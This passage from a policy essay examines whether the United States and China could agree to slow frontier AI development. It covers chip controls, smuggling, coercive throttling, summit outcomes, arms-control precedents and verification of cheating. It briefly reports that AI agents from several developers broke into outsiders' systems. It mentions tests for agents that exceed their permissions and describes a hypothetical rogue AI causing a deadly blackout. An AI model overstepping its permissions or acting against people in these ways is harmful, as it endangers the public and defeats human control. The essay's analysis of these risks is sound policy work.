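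Yet the best Chinese models are only about six months behind, partly because Chinese developers learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers so closely. Chip controls don't stop Chinese developers from using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, or from copying efficiency gains that American companies have already proven. The controls also don't stop spies, who may steal secrets or model weights.

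Smuggling weakens the controls further. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of sending, or trying to send, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's training limit in under five days. The largest American data centres have far more chips than that, so smuggling on this scale would threaten a strict cap much more than it would threaten America's lead.

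A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting a data centre abroad and using it over the internet. The American rule of November 2026, described earlier, tightened the controls on chips that Chinese companies rent. Such controls depend heavily on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, since a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere. Knowing who the customers are would also help inspectors enforce an international agreement.

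The United States has not consistently tried to deny China advanced chips. The Trump administration lifted its ban on sales of the H200 chip to China in January 2026, subject to a 25 per cent tax. The Washington Times reports that no sales had been finalised by May, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick called China's policy an obstacle. If Beijing is willing to go without American chips to build up its own industry, a threat to withhold them is weaker than the gap in computing power suggests.

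### Threatening trade to get an agreement

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal to slow AI development ("pacing") that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to further restrict its supply of chips and computing power.

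This uses coercion to reach an agreement. China could still refuse, but refusing would have worse consequences for it than before. Existing chip controls can serve this purpose only if the United States offers to relax them in return for restraint. A law that stopped the president from lifting the controls would therefore make them a more reliable way to deny China chips, but less useful in negotiations.

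To see what such a threat could achieve, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and losing it is worth −100. The two states could make an equal deal, worth 0 to each, or one that preserves America's lead, worth 50 to the United States and −50 to China. Throttling cuts China's chance of winning from 40 to 20 per cent. In the last two rows, racing also carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100 to each state.

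| China's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Value of racing to China | Value of racing to the US | Deal that both prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −20 | 20 | Neither |
| 20% | 0 | −60 | 60 | Neither |
| 40% | 20% | −36 | −4 | The equal deal |
| 20% | 20% | −68 | 28 | The deal that preserves America's lead |

Without the risk of disaster, throttling makes China more willing to accept a bad deal but makes the United States less willing to accept any deal, because it expects to win the race. The shared danger makes an agreement possible here, and throttling improves the terms the United States can get. Other downsides of racing for both states, such as a higher risk of war, would have the same effect as the risk of disaster.

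The third row resembles an older argument by the same two scholars, who wrote in Lawfare in March 2025 that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for powerful military technology is. An effective throttle makes the race less close and so weakens the case for a truce, which is one reason to prefer a threat that never has to be carried out.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that economic pressure on China probably won't work. It says that American pressure over the past decade met none of the conditions for success, the first of which is that the target depends on the country threatening it much more than that country depends on the target. Intel, Qualcomm and some other American chipmakers earned more in China than in the United States. In 2025 China also showed that it could retaliate with export controls of its own. So if throttling led to a long trade war, American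 companies might press their government to give up before China did.

Chinese officials may also see any link between chips and pacing as proof that pacing is a trick. When Amodei proposed a global slowdown in September, he also supported tighter controls on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Chinese state media called the slowdown a ploy to delay China's AI. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, published in the state-run Global Times, warns that the United States could use the language of arms control to entrench its advantages, but the newspaper accepts the principle of reciprocal constraints.

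The form of the limit affects how China would see it. If each state froze its computing power at today's level, the United States would keep its 7-fold or 16-fold advantage. A cap on the size of training runs would let China catch up to the cap, so it would be easier for China to accept than a freeze, but harder for the United States.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in California in 2023 for their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI, and both countries sent delegations to Switzerland the following year. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials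 naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two presidents still agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks then lapsed until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials in both countries. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the American delegation in 2024, says that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly. He thinks that having several capable models of its own has also made China more confident. But he warns that Beijing might welcome an American slowdown as a chance to sell its models around the world.

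Relations worsened before Xi's visit to Washington in September. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of systematically extracting data from American competitors. China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal industry practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished Chinese companies for it.

The summit led to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange of views on risks and benefits, which the American government calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The two governments planned their next exchange for November. The Chinese account stated that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements restrict nobody's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement. It compares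 them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that made an accidental war less likely.

*Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) calls the summit a possible "fatal blunder" because the governments and the industry chose ceremony over action. That judgement is fair if limits on frontier AI were achievable in September, but there is little evidence that they were. Trump had just rejected a slowdown, and neither government had expected a breakthrough. An incident channel is also worth having even without such limits, since AI agents from several American developers had already broken into outsiders' systems that year.

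The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* calls incident reporting the most feasible kind of cooperation. It also discusses shared methods for testing models, which could help the two states agree on what counts as a dangerous hacking capability. Global Times likewise suggests starting with incident reports and tests for agents that exceed their permissions. Neither step would require a state to give up a lead, which is probably why they appeal to both sides.

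### What arms-control negotiators expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the American government on AI risk, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that a US-China AI treaty is unlikely if things continue as they are. They explained why on Liron Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. A treaty would need the Senate's approval, which Jeremie Harris considers a "non-starter", and the United States does not yet have the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped.

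The Senate is less of an obstacle than the missing technology, because an American president can make an agreement with another country without submitting it as a treaty, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015. But the next president can abandon it just as easily, and Donald Trump abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018. China would have good reason to worry about this before dismantling anything it could not quickly rebuild.

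The Harrises expect Trump and Xi to negotiate directly after an "AI Chernobyl", an accident bad enough to frighten them both. Their example is a rogue AI that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and causes two million deaths. They want the United States to prepare the means of enforcing a deal before such an accident happens. That advice is sensible even for people who doubt the forecast, because inspection technology takes years to develop and an emergency may leave only weeks.

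The nuclear precedent gives their prediction some support. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, says that nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The following year the two states agreed to set up a hotline and ban most nuclear tests. China has never been through such a crisis, which CFR thinks helps explain its distrust of arms control. Chinese analysts also believe that arms-control negotiations weakened the Soviet Union.

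However, a disaster might not lead to cooperation. Each government might blame the other's AI, and a state that saw how destructive the technology was might decide that it had to have the best version. The Cuban missile crisis left both sides with a clear idea of what they had nearly done, whereas after an AI accident, investigators might need months to work out which system had caused it and why.

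R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes any enforceable limit on American AI. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as warnings. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing the convention. These cases show that a state can use an agreement to gain an advantage. But the convention had no inspections, so its failure is a better argument against unverified promises than against limits both sides can check.

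The nuclear analogy is weakest on verification. Enriching uranium takes equipment with few other uses, while the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a customer-service chatbot. A country that gave up frontier AI might also lose a large source of growth, whereas giving up nuclear weapons does little economic harm. But advanced chips come from very few factories, which makes new ones easier to count than the thousands of laboratories that could work on biological weapons.

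### Whether an agreement needs a threat behind it

Some agreements hold without a threat because they require states to give up very little. The 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear weapons included no inspections or penalties, but neither side had much reason to break it, because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. A channel for reporting incidents is similar, since both governments benefit from a quick explanation after an accident.

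Limits on frontier training would require much more. RAND finds that fear of catastrophe deters only some cheating. Only the risk of being caught would deter a state that thinks it can reach AGI first without causing a disaster, so the other side has to be able to detect cheating and respond to it.

The threat to resume racing may be enough to deter cheating without sanctions or sabotage, as in a pause among developers. Suppose a state that cheats gains a month's lead for every month it goes undetected, and needs a six-month lead to dominate its rival. If inspectors detect the cheating within two months, the state has given up a safe pause for a race in which it leads by at most two months. That leaves it worse off if it fears the race.

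A shared interest and good monitoring can be enough to sustain restraint between two evenly matched states, but they are much less reliable if one state is far ahead. War on the Rocks notes that the leader would have no incentive to join a monitoring system if a large lead gave it a lasting and decisive advantage. The threat to resume racing also fails against a leader whose rival could not catch up. The weaker state would then need another source of pressure, such as control over materials for making chips.

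RAND adds that verification becomes less effective as AGI appears close, because little time is left to punish a state that cheats. It recommends tying what a state receives after AGI arrives to how it behaved beforehand, for example by giving a state that cheated a smaller share of the benefits. This arrangement would have to be in place early, and it would fail if the cheating state became powerful enough to ignore it.

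The United States might also be able to slow down somewhat without any agreement. ChinaTalk argues that if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, delaying their release would slow China too. A six-month delay would leave Chinese developers with about six months' fewer new models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. But delaying release would not stop American companies from building more capable models internally. ChinaTalk expects that limiting these companies' computing or automated research would reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

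Even if states could keep an agreement without threatening each other, each would still have to threaten its own developers with punishment. A promise by the American government to limit training means little unless it can stop OpenAI or Anthropic from exceeding the limit, and a company that expects to gain billions by doing so has to believe it would be caught and punished. RAND's model implies that restraint depends on whichever state finds it harder to make its own industry transparent. China's approval process reveals little about what a developer is training before launch, and the United States has no licensing system.
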